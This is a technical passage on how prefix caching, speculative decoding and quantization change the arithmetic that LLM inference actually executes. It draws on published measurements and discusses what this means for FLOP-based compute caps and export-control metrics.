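| Service | Source | Hit rate | Input tokens for each one prefilled |
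|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, chat | Arya and colleagues | 27%, achieved | 1.4 |
| Microsoft, coding agent | Arya and colleagues | 50%, achieved | 2.0 |
| Microsoft, office assistant | Arya and colleagues | 51%, achieved | 2.0 |
| Alibaba, requests from programs | Wang and colleagues | 54%, possible | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek, all traffic, February 2025 | Atlas Cloud | 56.3%, achieved | 2.3 |
| Alibaba, chatbots and other consumer services | Wang and colleagues | 62%, possible | 2.6 |
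| Microsoft, Deep Research | Arya and colleagues | 80%, achieved | 5.1 |
| Claude Code and Codex | Zhu and colleagues | 95.7%, achieved | 23 |
| AgentX | vLLM | above 96%, possible | more than 25 |
| DeepSeek's coding-agent logs | Wu and colleagues | 98.7%, possible | 76 |

The last column grows much faster than the hit rate because the arithmetic depends on the miss rate. Raising the hit rate from 50 to 60 percent cuts the remaining prefill arithmetic by a fifth, while raising it from 96 to 98 percent cuts it by half.

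Part of this spread comes from differences in workload. An agent that resends a long history at every step gives a cache much more to reuse than a user who asks a single question. The two services in Liu and colleagues' study show this difference in their traffic, independent of any server's performance. One carried mostly agent traffic and processed 10.5 billion tokens, of which 0.63 billion were distinct, a total-to-distinct ratio of 17 to 1. The other had a broader mix with more human conversation, and its ratio was about 4 to 1.

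But the hit rate depends on more than the type of work. Microsoft's coding agent reused half its input, far less than Claude Code and Codex, although Microsoft's logs for that agent add up tokens over whole sessions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Arya and colleagues call reuse "a serving outcome rather than an intrinsic workload property", and their routing data support this. Large services run the same model on several deployments, which are separate groups of machines, and one deployment may not be able to use another's cache. The mean hit rate for Deep Research was 88.9 percent when consecutive calls went to the same deployment, but 29.0 percent when the next call went to the same model on another deployment in the region. Few calls switched deployments, and those that did may have differed in other ways, but the office assistant, which uses only one model, showed a similar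 drop, from 64.8 to 27.7 percent.

### The cost of a coffee break

If the twentieth call of the example task arrives while the cache is intact, the server passes 1,500 tokens through the weights: 1,000 tokens of tool results and 500 of output. Suppose instead that the agent has to wait for the user's approval before that call, and the server evicts the cache in the meantime. The call then takes 39,000 token passes, 26 times as many, for the same prompt, model and answer. This one miss raises the count for the whole task from 39,000 to 76,500. With the median figures from Zhu and colleagues' logs, the factor for a single call would be about 110.

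Whether ten minutes is too long depends on the provider. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* describes a mode in which a user-created cache stays valid for five minutes. According to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*, the company's servers usually clear an unused cache after a few hours to a few days, but the service is "best-effort" and doesn't guarantee a hit.

Operators have good reason to evict early. Arya and colleagues estimate that holding the cache of every open Deep Research session at its largest size would take 502 terabytes of GPU memory, assuming the models store as much per token as Llama 2 70B, as the example model does. Evicting after an idle hour would cut this to 141 terabytes while raising the share of calls that must recompute their context only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent. That share would be 6.7 percent with a five-minute limit and 14.1 percent with a one-minute limit.

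A busy server may evict a user's cache even if the user never pauses. Arya and colleagues replayed the busiest hour of Deep Research traffic with a tenth of the memory needed to avoid all eviction. With the usual rule, which evicts the sessions idle longest, 63 percent of calls had to recompute their context, and with a rule that had perfect foresight, 31 percent did. Keeping evicted caches in fewer bits, a form of quantization, did better than either rule. So if a cap applied to executed FLOPs, an agent could use up its allowance because other customers' traffic had evicted its cache.

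### One changed token

Prefix caching works only up to the first difference between two prompts. If the agent's software put the current time at the top of every prompt, the server would have to process the whole prompt in each of the 20 calls, and the total would go back to 495,000 token passes. If it put the time at the end, the server would recompute only a few tokens. When DeepSeek (2024) introduced its disk cache, it warned customers that a match in the middle of the input would not count as a cache hit.

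Some newer models have stricter caching rules because they mix ordinary attention with layers that keep only recent tokens. For those layers, the server needs a saved state at exactly the point where the shared text ends. DeepSeek's documentation gives the example of three questions about one financial report. The first request processes the report and the first question but leaves no saved state at the end of the report. The second request therefore misses the cache, and the server has to process the report again. The server then detects the shared text and saves a state where it ends, which the third request can reuse. For such models, vLLM similarly saves a state in the middle of a prompt once the same beginning appears a second time.

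When a conversation nears the model's length limit, agent software may also replace it with a summary, after which the old cache no longer matches. Zhu and colleagues found such summaries in 9.7 percent of sessions. In Microsoft's Deep Research, 91 percent of sessions with more than one call had at least one call with a shorter input than the previous call, though the logs don't record why. Later calls need less computation when the text is shorter, which may outweigh the loss of the cache.

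If a program looks up several documents for each question and puts them in a different order each time, exact caching can reuse only the documents before the first change in order. Researchers have tried to relax this exact-match rule. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (Ray, Feamster and Jiang, 2026) reviews methods for doing this, including CacheBlend, which joins the stored caches of separate passages and recomputes only some of the tokens. This saves arithmetic, but the reused keys and values were computed without the passages that now come before them, so the model's scores change and its output can too. A provider that uses such a method can claim similar quality, but not the same tokens or probabilities.

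### Attention to cached text

A cache hit saves the server from processing old tokens again, but every new token still has to attend to them. In the twentieth call with an intact cache, the 1,500 new tokens take 2.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs in the weights and another 1.5 × 10¹⁴ in attention, so attention accounts for 42 percent of the total. With attention included, the coffee break multiplies the call's arithmetic by 21 instead of 26. For the median call in Zhu and colleagues' logs, run on the example model, the factor would fall from 110 to about 72. Perfect caching would still reduce the whole task from 8.7 × 10¹⁶ to 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

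For the same reason, a hit rate doesn't translate directly into FLOPs saved. In the example model, recomputing the token at position 38,000 takes 71 percent more arithmetic than recomputing the first. Liu and colleagues point out that two eviction rules with the same hit rate can therefore leave the server with different amounts of work.

Prices are also a poor guide to how much arithmetic caching saves. Anthropic and OpenAI charge about a tenth as much for a cached token as for an uncached one. At those rates, cached input made up 59.5 percent of the total cost of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, even though the servers had skipped most of the arithmetic for it.

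### When recomputing beats loading

The server also has to fetch a stored cache before using it. For the twentieth call, the keys and values of the earlier 37,500 tokens take up 12.3 gigabytes. One H100 at full rated speed could recompute them in 5.3 seconds, counting only the arithmetic that uses the model's weights. Fetching them from main memory at 32 gigabytes per second would take 0.4 seconds, but a 10-gigabit internet link would take almost 10 seconds.

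Measurements show the same split between fast and slow storage. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) compared loading the KV cache with recomputing it for several Llama models. For a model with 8 billion parameters on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, loading from disk ran at 0.38 to 0.53 times the speed of recomputing for texts shorter than 20,000 tokens, and became faster only beyond 50,000 tokens. Loading from main memory was consistently faster, by up to 17 times for the same model on a newer chip.

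Storing a cache also costs money for as long as it is kept. Ray and colleagues compared this cost with the cost of recomputing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose cache is very compact, at about 1 gigabyte per 100,000 tokens (the example model would need 33). On Amazon's cloud, storing the cache was cheaper for a day, but recomputing it was cheaper than storing it for a month. On Microsoft's cloud, storing was still cheaper after a month. At GMI, a smaller provider with high storage prices, recomputing was cheaper even for a single day. A company serving the model at the lowest cost would therefore perform different amounts of arithmetic for the same request, depending on where it rented its machines.

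Agents make this trade more extreme because they reuse a lot of text and add little. For the coding agents that Wu and colleagues studied, a server running DeepSeek-V3.2 has to load about 22 gigabytes of cache for every 10¹⁵ FLOPs of prefill, so the chips sit idle while they wait for data. Wu and colleagues loaded part of the cache through network connections that the decode machines weren't using, which raised throughput by up to 1.87 times without reducing the arithmetic per task.

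When chips would otherwise be waiting for data, an operator can use their spare capacity to recompute results instead of storing them. The *DeepSeek-V4* report describes this choice for the layers that keep only recent tokens. The operator can store every key and value from these layers on disk and recompute nothing, or store them only at regular intervals and recompute the tokens since the last saved point. The interval is adjustable, and a longer one uses less disk space but more FLOPs for the same answer.

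## Why does speculative decoding do more arithmetic for the same text?

Speculative decoding raises the executed FLOP count, whereas caching lowers it. Operators accept the extra arithmetic because the model writes faster. Both methods leave the output unchanged, apart from the rounding effects described earlier. Speculative decoding usually uses two models. The target model produces the output the user wants, and the draft model, which needs much less computation, predicts what the target will write next.

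Speculative decoding works because memory speed, rather than arithmetic, limits ordinary decoding. If five guesses for the next tokens are already available, the target model can process them along with the latest token in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The chip then uses each weight six times per fetch instead of once, so it does six times the arithmetic in nearly the same time. When most of the guesses are right, the pass yields several tokens instead of one.

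### Guess, check and correct

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, set out the algorithm, which repeats the following round:

1. The draft model writes γ tokens, one after another, and the software keeps the probabilities it picked them from.
2. The target model processes all γ guesses in one parallel pass. This gives its own probabilities at γ + 1 positions: one for each guess, and one for the token after the last guess.
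3. The software checks the guesses from left to right. If the target gives a guessed token probability p and the draft gave it q, the software keeps the guess with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards that guess and all later ones, which continued a text that no longer exists. It then draws a replacement. To get the replacement's probabilities, it subtracts q from p for every token in the vocabulary, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
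5. If the software keeps all γ guesses, it draws one more token from the target's probabilities at the last position.

Suppose the target would write "sat" with probability 60 percent and "ran" with 40 percent, while the draft would write them with 30 and 70 percent. In 100 rounds, on average, the draft guesses "sat" 30 times, and the software always keeps it. The draft guesses "ran" 70 times, and the software keeps four in seven of those, or 40. In the other 30 rounds, the software replaces "ran" with "sat", because "sat" is the only word with a higher probability under the target than under the draft. The result is 60 times "sat" and 40 times "ran", which matches the target's probabilities.

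The general proof adds the probabilities of the two ways the software can output a token x. The draft guesses x and the software keeps it with probability q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). The software rejects a guess with probability 1 minus the sum of these minimums over all tokens, which equals the sum of max(0, p − q). Step 4 divides by this same sum when it rescales, so the two cancel, and x arrives as a replacement with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding the two cases gives p(x).

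The proof doesn't require a good draft model. Drafting tokens at random would leave the output distribution unchanged but waste nearly all the work of checking them.

### The expected number of operations

The acceptance rate, α, is the probability that the software keeps a guess once it has kept all the earlier ones in the round. Leviathan and colleagues simplify by assuming that α is the same at every position. A round always yields one token. It yields a second if the first guess survives, which has probability α, a third with probability α², and so on. The expected number of tokens per round is therefore

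1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

The target does the arithmetic for γ + 1 tokens in each round, whether or not the software keeps them. The draft processes γ tokens, each at a fraction ĉ of the target's cost. Dividing this total by the expected number of tokens gives the factor by which speculative decoding multiplies the operations:

(1 − α)(γĉ + γ + 1) / (1 − α^(γ+1))

With α = 0.8, γ = 5 and ĉ = 0.01, a round costs as much arithmetic as 6.05 ordinary tokens and yields 3.69, so the factor is 1.64. Leviathan and colleagues give a table for a draft that costs nothing:

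| Acceptance rate | Guesses per round | Operations | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.53× | 1.96× |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.58× | 2.53× |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.23× | 2.44× |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.63× | 3.69× |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.11× | 2.71× |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.60× | 6.86× |

The speed column assumes that checking all the guesses takes no longer than writing one token. The operations factor can't fall below 1, because a round can't yield more tokens than the target model processes. An operator minimizing FLOPs would therefore never use speculative decoding. A cap on executed FLOPs would push operators to turn it off, which would make the model slower but not less capable.

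In tests with real models, the draft that sped up decoding the most used more arithmetic than a slower alternative. Leviathan and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL to translate English into German for one user at a time with greedy decoding. A draft of 77 million parameters had an acceptance rate of 0.75 and made translation 3.4 times as fast. A draft of 800 million parameters had a higher acceptance rate, 0.82, but took longer to run, and translation was only 1.7 times as fast. With seven guesses per round, and ĉ set to each draft's size relative to T5-XXL, the formula gives 2.2 times the operations of ordinary decoding for the small draft and 1.9 times for the large one.

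At the other extreme, a table that looks up a likely next word from the previous one had an acceptance rate of about 0.2. With three guesses per round, each taking negligible computation, translation should run 1.25 times as fast but use 3.2 times as many operations.

### The twenty-call task with a draft model

In the twenty-call task, the model writes 10,000 tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with ordinary decoding. With a 700-million-parameter draft model (ĉ = 0.01), five guesses per round and an acceptance rate of 0.8, speculative decoding would take 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. It would need about 2,700 target passes instead of 10,000, so for a user served alone, the time spent fetching weights would fall from seven minutes to two.

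Speculative decoding raises the whole task's arithmetic by only 1.3 percent without prefix caching, because prefill accounts for most of the total. With perfect prefix caching, the total is much smaller to begin with, so the increase is 16 percent.

The formula leaves out the operations a separate draft model needs because it must also process the prompts. Without caching, this takes another 6.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, three quarters as much as speculation adds during decode. A rule that counted only the target model's operations would miss all of the draft model's operations.

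An acceptance rate of 0.8 is also on the high side for a model of this size. In *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026) estimated acceptance rates for many pairs of models. For Llama 3 70B, their estimates were 0.60 with a 125M-parameter draft model from an older family, 0.70 with a 0.5B Qwen draft model, and 0.74 with a 3B Qwen draft model. At 0.70, five guesses per round would roughly double the decode arithmetic.

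### One target pass or six?

For a target model with M parameters and a draft model with N, Bozorgkhoo and Molybog put the FLOPs of one round at 2(M + γN). The draft's share, 2γN, matches the earlier formula, but they count only 2M for the target, the FLOPs for a single token, while Leviathan and colleagues count 2M(γ + 1).

For the example task the two methods give very different answers:

| Method | Target tokens charged per round | Decode FLOPs for the task |
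|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | (no rounds) | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Leviathan and colleagues | 6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bozorgkhoo and Molybog | 1 | 0.4 × 10¹⁵ |

A provider using the lower count could report that speculative decoding cut its decode FLOPs by more than 70 percent, even though its chips performed 64 percent more operations.

Leviathan and colleagues' formula counts arithmetic operations. Each token requires two FLOPs per parameter, and the target pass processes γ + 1 tokens. Processing them in parallel reduces memory reads, but the chip still has to multiply every weight by a number from each token.

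The expression 2(M + γN) behaves like an estimate of time. When a chip spends its time fetching weights, a pass takes about as long for six tokens as for one, and that time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. A round takes as long as one target pass plus γ draft passes, so its time is roughly proportional to M + γN. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog derive their throughput formula from Leviathan and colleagues' formula for time by replacing the ratio of the two models' running times with the ratio of their sizes.

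They justify using FLOPs by the strong correlation between computation and running time, and they tested their predictions by measuring running time. Their formula implies that the best draft model is about 200 times smaller than the target. On one A100, with a 13-billion-parameter target and one request at a time, the drafts closest to the predicted size were the fastest. This supports using the formula to predict speed for a single user, but not to count operations, because a formula that counted them correctly would have put the best number of guesses at zero.

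### More arithmetic and less speed

The speedup depends on the chip checking several guesses in about the time it takes to generate one ordinary token. Chordiya tested this on an Apple laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory, using five pairings of small Qwen2.5 models and two kinds of software. Each pairing generated 128 tokens for each of 28 prompts, with four guesses per round. Two pairings ran at 1.57 and 1.40 times the speed of ordinary decoding, while the other three slowed to 0.52, 0.50 and 0.33 times.

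In the slowest pairing, the draft model took 18.0 milliseconds per token and the target took 13.6 milliseconds alone, so no acceptance rate could have made that draft worthwhile. The other cause, which affected all three slow pairings, was that the target models ran on software that handled each token separately in passes of two to seven tokens, fetching the weights again each time. With a 7-billion-parameter target, a pass over five tokens took 165 milliseconds, compared with about 43 for an ordinary token. That pairing did roughly twice the arithmetic of ordinary decoding and ran at about half the speed.

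Chordiya also varied the number of guesses for the fastest pairing, a 3-billion-parameter target model with a 0.5-billion-parameter draft model. The last column of the table below is calculated from his acceptance figures, assuming each draft token takes a sixth as much arithmetic as a target token.

| Guesses per round | Share of guesses kept | Speed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 1.34× | 1.3× |
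| 2 | 60.2% | 1.55× | 1.5× |
| 4 | 42.1% | 1.52× | 2.1× |
| 6 | 37.8% | 1.61× | 2.4× |
| 8 | 25.6% | 1.27× | 3.4× |
| 10 | 22.2% | 1.06× | 3.9× |
| 12 | 22.8% | 1.14× | 4.0× |

The speeds for two, four and six guesses are too close to rank, since each comes from only eight prompts. But the arithmetic rises by more than half from two guesses to six. So two operators could run the same models at about the same speed and report quite different FLOPs.

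The share of kept guesses falls partly because the software discards every guess after a wrong one. In the main test of the same pairing, it kept 66 percent of first guesses but only 24 percent of fourth guesses. The share of kept guesses is therefore lower than α, which counts only the guesses that the software checks.

### Newer drafts

Many recent systems replace the separate draft model with a small draft head, which is one or a few extra layers added to the target model. These layers take the target's internal state as input and predict the next token. Some developers train the head along with the model and ship the two together, which is known as multi-token prediction. EAGLE-3 is the same kind of head, but developers add it to a model that has already been trained.

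A drafting head that makes few guesses per round wastes little arithmetic. Sah (2026), in *Beneath the Tokens*, tested Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model with its Google-supplied drafter, using two guesses per round and one request at a time. The model wrote 1.91 to 2.19 times as fast as in ordinary decoding. Each pass over three positions yielded between 2.37 and 2.60 tokens, so the target model did 16 to 27 percent more arithmetic for the same text, not counting the drafter's own.

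Longer drafts waste much more arithmetic. Finn, in *Adaptive speculative decoding*, recorded over half a million rounds for each of two drafters on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The model accepted about 3.0 of every 8 guesses from its own head, and about 3.4 of every 16 from DFlash, which guesses a block of 16 tokens in one pass. DFlash runs nearly 1 billion parameters at each of its 16 positions, including the final scoring against the vocabulary, so one draft takes about as much arithmetic as five tokens from the target. That is too much to ignore, though earlier analyses could treat the arithmetic of drafting as almost zero.

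In other systems, the draft proposes several candidates at each step, forming a tree, and the target checks all the branches in one pass. A full tree with two candidates at each of three steps contains 14 guesses, of which at most three can be accepted. The target then processes 15 positions for at most four tokens, or at least 3.75 times the ordinary arithmetic. Practical systems prune the unlikely branches, but the gain in speed can still be modest. In *Speculative Speculative Decoding*, Kumar, Dao and May (2026) ran Llama 3.1 70B with a separate 1-billion-parameter draft that guessed ten steps ahead. The setup generated 182 tokens per second with one candidate per step, 202 with three and 160 with five.

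Kumar and colleagues' own method does the extra arithmetic in the draft model. In ordinary speculative decoding, the draft model waits while the target model checks its guesses. Their method runs the draft model on a separate chip, so it can keep working during the check. It predicts the likely results, meaning how many guesses the target will accept and which token will follow them, and prepares a new set of guesses for each. If one of these predictions is right, the next guesses are ready immediately.

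Most of this work goes unused. With five guesses per round, the check can stop at six points. If the draft model prepares for four possible next tokens at each point, it must cover 24 cases and writes 120 tokens per round instead of 5. In the twenty-call task, this would raise the operations factor from 1.64 to 1.95, assuming the same acceptance rate and a prediction that always succeeds. Kumar and colleagues say the method uses "even more FLOPs" to reduce delay. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 55 tokens per second with ordinary decoding, 162 with their version of speculative decoding and 256 with the new method, though the new method used five H100s and the others used four.

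Speculative decoding can use less electricity even though it does more arithmetic. Reading a byte from memory takes about 93 picojoules on a recent NVIDIA chip, while a 16-bit operation takes about 0.5, according to figures cited in *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026). The paper measured the energy use of 11 models with five kinds of drafter. For a single user, the best drafter for each model saved a median of 54 percent of the energy used in decode. A cap on FLOPs would therefore discourage a method that often saves energy.

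### How other users change the count

Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and a busy server has less idle capacity. When many users share each pass, the extra guesses compete with other users' tokens for that capacity. Ma and colleagues found that for Qwen3-14B the best energy saving fell from 54 percent with one request to 18 percent with 64. *JS²* (2026) reports that in large enough batches even one guess per round can make a server slower, so the software has to be able to turn speculation off.

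Serving programs have therefore begun to adjust the number of guesses to the load. Malvankar, Castro and Mitchell (2026), in *TableTune*, describe how vLLM does this. The operator supplies a table of batch sizes, and the server looks up the number of guesses before each step. The example in vLLM's documentation would have the following effect on the twenty-call task, with an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a ĉ of 0.01:

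| Requests in the batch | Guesses per round | Decode FLOPs for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | 3 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 65 to 128 | 1 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 129 to 512 | 0 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The same task would take the most arithmetic on a quiet night and the least at the busiest hour. With perfect prefix caching, the difference is about 9 percent of the task's total. Losing a cache has a far larger effect, but both effects are caused by what other customers are doing.

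The best draft length also depends on the chip. Malvankar and colleagues built a tool that times each combination of batch size and draft length, then picks the fastest draft length for each batch size. For a small Qwen3 model with an EAGLE-3 head and 100 requests in the batch, it chose a draft length of two tokens on an H100, one on a T4 and zero on an A10G. The T4 and A10G are older or smaller NVIDIA chips than the H100.

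Other systems also adjust for how accurate the guesses are. *TIDE* (2026) turns speculation on or off according to the batch size and the acceptance rate. *FASER* (2026) chooses a separate number of guesses for each request, based on recent batches. In such systems, the amount of arithmetic depends on other users' requests and on how predictable the text is. With three guesses per round, Malvankar and colleagues' EAGLE-3 head yielded 2.43 tokens per pass on mathematics but only 1.81 on translation. The target model therefore did about 1.6 times the ordinary arithmetic for mathematics and 2.2 times for translation, not counting the head's own arithmetic. Ma and colleagues found that every trained drafter they tested did worse on Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, than on English.

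Even when a server chooses the number of guesses separately for each request, one user's text can affect another's FLOP count. Some servers process the same number of positions for every request in a batch. *PolyGraph* (2026) notes that such a batch runs at the length of its longest draft. Suppose the example task asks for three guesses per round, but another user's text is so predictable that the server makes eight guesses for it. The target then processes nine positions for each request. If the example task doesn't benefit from its extra positions, its decode takes 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs instead of 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

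In mixture-of-experts models, the gain from speculation may not shrink as load rises. With a single user, checking each guess tends to require experts (blocks of parameters) that the chip hasn't fetched yet, which adds memory traffic as well as arithmetic. *The economics of speculative decoding* calculates that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which picks 6 of 256 experts for each token in every layer, the best number of guesses can be zero in small batches. In larger batches, the chip has already fetched most of the experts for other users' tokens, so checking a guess adds less memory traffic.

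Malvankar and colleagues measured a similar effect on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Three guesses per round was the fastest fixed setting at every load from 2 to 96 simultaneous requests. vLLM's example table, which cuts the number of guesses as the batch grows, reduced throughput by 17.5 percent at 96 requests. An operator who tuned such a model for speed would therefore keep the extra arithmetic even on a busy server.

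## What does quantization do to the count?

Unlike caching and speculative decoding, which change how many operations a server performs, quantization changes the operations themselves by storing or computing the model's numbers in fewer bits. The FLOP count can fall almost to zero while the number of multiplications stays the same, because FLOPs include only floating-point operations and a quantized model may multiply integers instead.

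### Number formats

A floating-point format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the size of the number, and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16 has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The most common FP8 format, E4M3, has four and three. FP4 has two and one, which leaves only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Integer formats space their values evenly. INT8 has 256 values and INT4 has 16.

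4-bit formats have too few values to cover a whole matrix of weights, so the software splits the matrix into small groups and stores a scale for each. With INT4, a group often has 128 weights. MXFP4 puts FP4 numbers in blocks of 32, and each block has an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses blocks of 16. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes its use of an FP8 scale for each block and a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. With the block scales included, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

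Suppose a group has four weights: −0.30, −0.07, 0.16 and 0.60. For integers, *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets the step between neighbouring values at (largest − smallest) / (2ᵇ − 1), where b is the number of bits. With 4 bits, the step is 0.90 / 15, or 0.06. With the smallest weight as the starting point, the four weights lie at 0, 3.8, 7.7 and 15 steps. The software rounds these to 0, 4, 8 and 15 and stores them with the step and the starting point.

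For NVFP4, the software picks a scale that turns the largest weight into 6, which here is 0.1. MXFP4 has to use a power of two, and the best one is 1/8. That turns 0.60 into 4.8, which rounds to 4. Converting everything back gives:

| Format | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| INT4 | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| NVFP4 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
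| MXFP4 | −0.25 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

One large weight can make the others in its group less accurate. If the fourth weight were 6.00, the INT4 step would grow to 0.42, and the second and third weights would both come back as 0.12. Smaller groups limit this error but need more scales.

### Storing weights in fewer bits

In the simplest kind of quantization, the server stores the weights in 4 bits but keeps the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, in 16 bits. Engineers write this as W4A16. The chip has no circuit for multiplying a 4-bit integer by a 16-bit float, so the software converts each weight back to 16 bits just before using it.

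The example model's weights shrink from 140 gigabytes to about 35, so they now fit on one H100. Fetching them takes 10 milliseconds instead of 42. For a user served alone, the 10,000 decode passes of the twenty-call task would need less than two minutes of fetching instead of seven, though the chip still performs all 6.93 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs.

It also has to convert the weights. *LiquidGEMM* (2025) presents a routine that converts eight 4-bit weights to 8-bit ones with seven instructions. Converting all 70 billion weights this way would take 6.1 × 10¹⁰ instructions per pass, nearly half as many as the FLOPs for one token. If 32 users shared the pass, each user's part would equal about 1.4 percent of those FLOPs. A FLOP count would leave this work out because the instructions operate on integers.

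Conversion can still take time because it runs on a GPU's general-purpose cores, while matrix multiplication runs on specialized tensor cores. On an A100, an operation on the general-purpose cores can take up to 50 times as long, according to *StreamDQ* (2026). Good software does the conversion while the chip is waiting for memory. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that one such program, Marlin, stays close to the ideal fourfold speedup for batches of up to 16 to 32. In larger batches, arithmetic limits the speed and the advantage disappears. A poor conversion program can eliminate the speedup even without large batches. In *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026), a model with INT4 weights at first ran slower than the 16-bit original.

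### Multiplying in fewer bits

The multiplications run at lower precision only if the software quantizes the activations as well as the weights. With 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8), an H100 can work at twice its 16-bit rate. The twenty-call task still takes 3.5 × 10¹⁶ multiply-adds, but at full rated speed they take 35 seconds instead of 70.

Different chips carry out 4-bit operations in different ways. NVIDIA's A100 multiplies INT4 numbers on its tensor cores at four times the 16-bit rate. The next generation, which includes the H100, runs the same instruction on its general-purpose cores as a series of 32-bit integer operations. Blackwell, the generation after that, drops INT4 and supports FP4 instead, as *APEX4* (2026) explains. Blackwell also applies the block scales inside the matrix instruction, whereas older chips need separate steps for them.

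Those steps are floating-point operations even when the matrix multiplication uses integers. With groups of 128, the chip adds up 128 integer products, scales the sum and adds it to a floating-point total, which is roughly one floating-point multiply-add for every 128 integer ones. But on an A100, the cores that do the floating-point work have only about 2 percent of the INT4 tensor cores' peak speed, so the scaling would take around 40 percent as long as the multiplication.

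### Storing the KV cache in fewer bits

Quantizing the KV cache mainly saves memory. The finished transcript of the twenty-call task takes up 12.8 gigabytes in 16 bits and 3.2 in 4 bits, apart from the scales. Each new token still attends to all the earlier ones, so the number of attention operations doesn't change, but the chip has much less to read. This helps most with long contexts, while quantizing the weights helps most with short ones, as Tiwari, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *QuantSpec*. (They use a 4-bit version of a model as its own draft, so each guess takes as many operations as a real token.)

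A smaller cache can also reduce the number of operations indirectly. A server with room for one transcript's cache at 16 bits could hold four at 4 bits, so a user's cache is more likely to still be there after a pause. In the coffee-break example, keeping the cache would save 37,500 token passes, or 5.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Quantized caches had this effect in the replay of Microsoft's Deep Research traffic described earlier.

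### A limit on FLOPs for a model that uses integers

A cap that counted only floating-point operations would hardly apply to a model that runs in integers. If the example model used INT8 for its matrix multiplications, with a scale for every 128 weights, the floating-point part of the weights term would fall from 6.93 × 10¹⁶ to about 5 × 10¹⁴, less than 1 percent of the original. With one scale for each row of a matrix, the chip would scale only the final sums, and the floating-point part would fall to about a ten-thousandth of the original.

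Attention would add to this if it stayed in floating point, as it often does. Liu, Sun and colleagues, for example, left the queries unquantized in their tests. In the twenty-call task without caching, attention takes 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about a fifth of the full count. An operator facing a literal cap on FLOPs would have a reason to do attention in integer arithmetic too.

The literal reading also treats nearly interchangeable formats differently. INT4 and FP4 both use 4 bits and multiply numbers chosen from a list of about 16, but only FP4 operations would count. *DNN Memory Footprint Reduction via Post-Training Intra-Layer Multi-Precision Quantization* (2024) calls FLOPs "obsolete" as a measure for networks that run in integers. Some laws include both formats by writing "integer or floating-point operations", but then a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

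### Weighting operations by their bits

The US government uses a measure that takes bits into account. To decide which chips need an export licence, it calculates a chip's total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule published in the Federal Register, is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second, and the formula multiplies it by 2 because each multiply-add is two operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication. A chip can reach the rule's example threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. The H100 scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits because it runs twice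 as fast at 8 bits.

A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) still uses this measure. It lets exporters apply for case-by-case review of certain chips bound for China if their TPP is below 21,000. It also limits memory bandwidth, which matters more than arithmetic for decode.

TPP describes what a chip could do in a second, but a task can be weighted the same way, by multiplying its number of operations by their bit length. Chips tend to speed up in proportion as the numbers get shorter, so the result roughly tracks the time a given chip would need at full speed. W4A16 doesn't reduce the result, because the weighting uses the bit length of the larger input, which is 16 bits.

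Researchers who design small, efficient networks usually weight each multiplication by the product of its two inputs' bit widths, so halving both widths cuts the count to a quarter. *Bayesian Bits* (2020) calls the weighted total the number of bit operations. *PokeBNN* (2021) uses the same weighting in a measure called arithmetic computation effort, because a circuit that multiplies an i-bit number by a j-bit number needs about i × j one-bit adders, and its energy use grows with the number of adders.

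For the twenty-call task without caching, the measures give the following results. They cover the weights term only and leave out conversions.

| Numbers the chip multiplies | FLOPs, read literally | Operations of any kind | Operations × bits | Multiply-adds × both widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| BF16, from weights stored in INT4 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.9 × 10¹⁸ |
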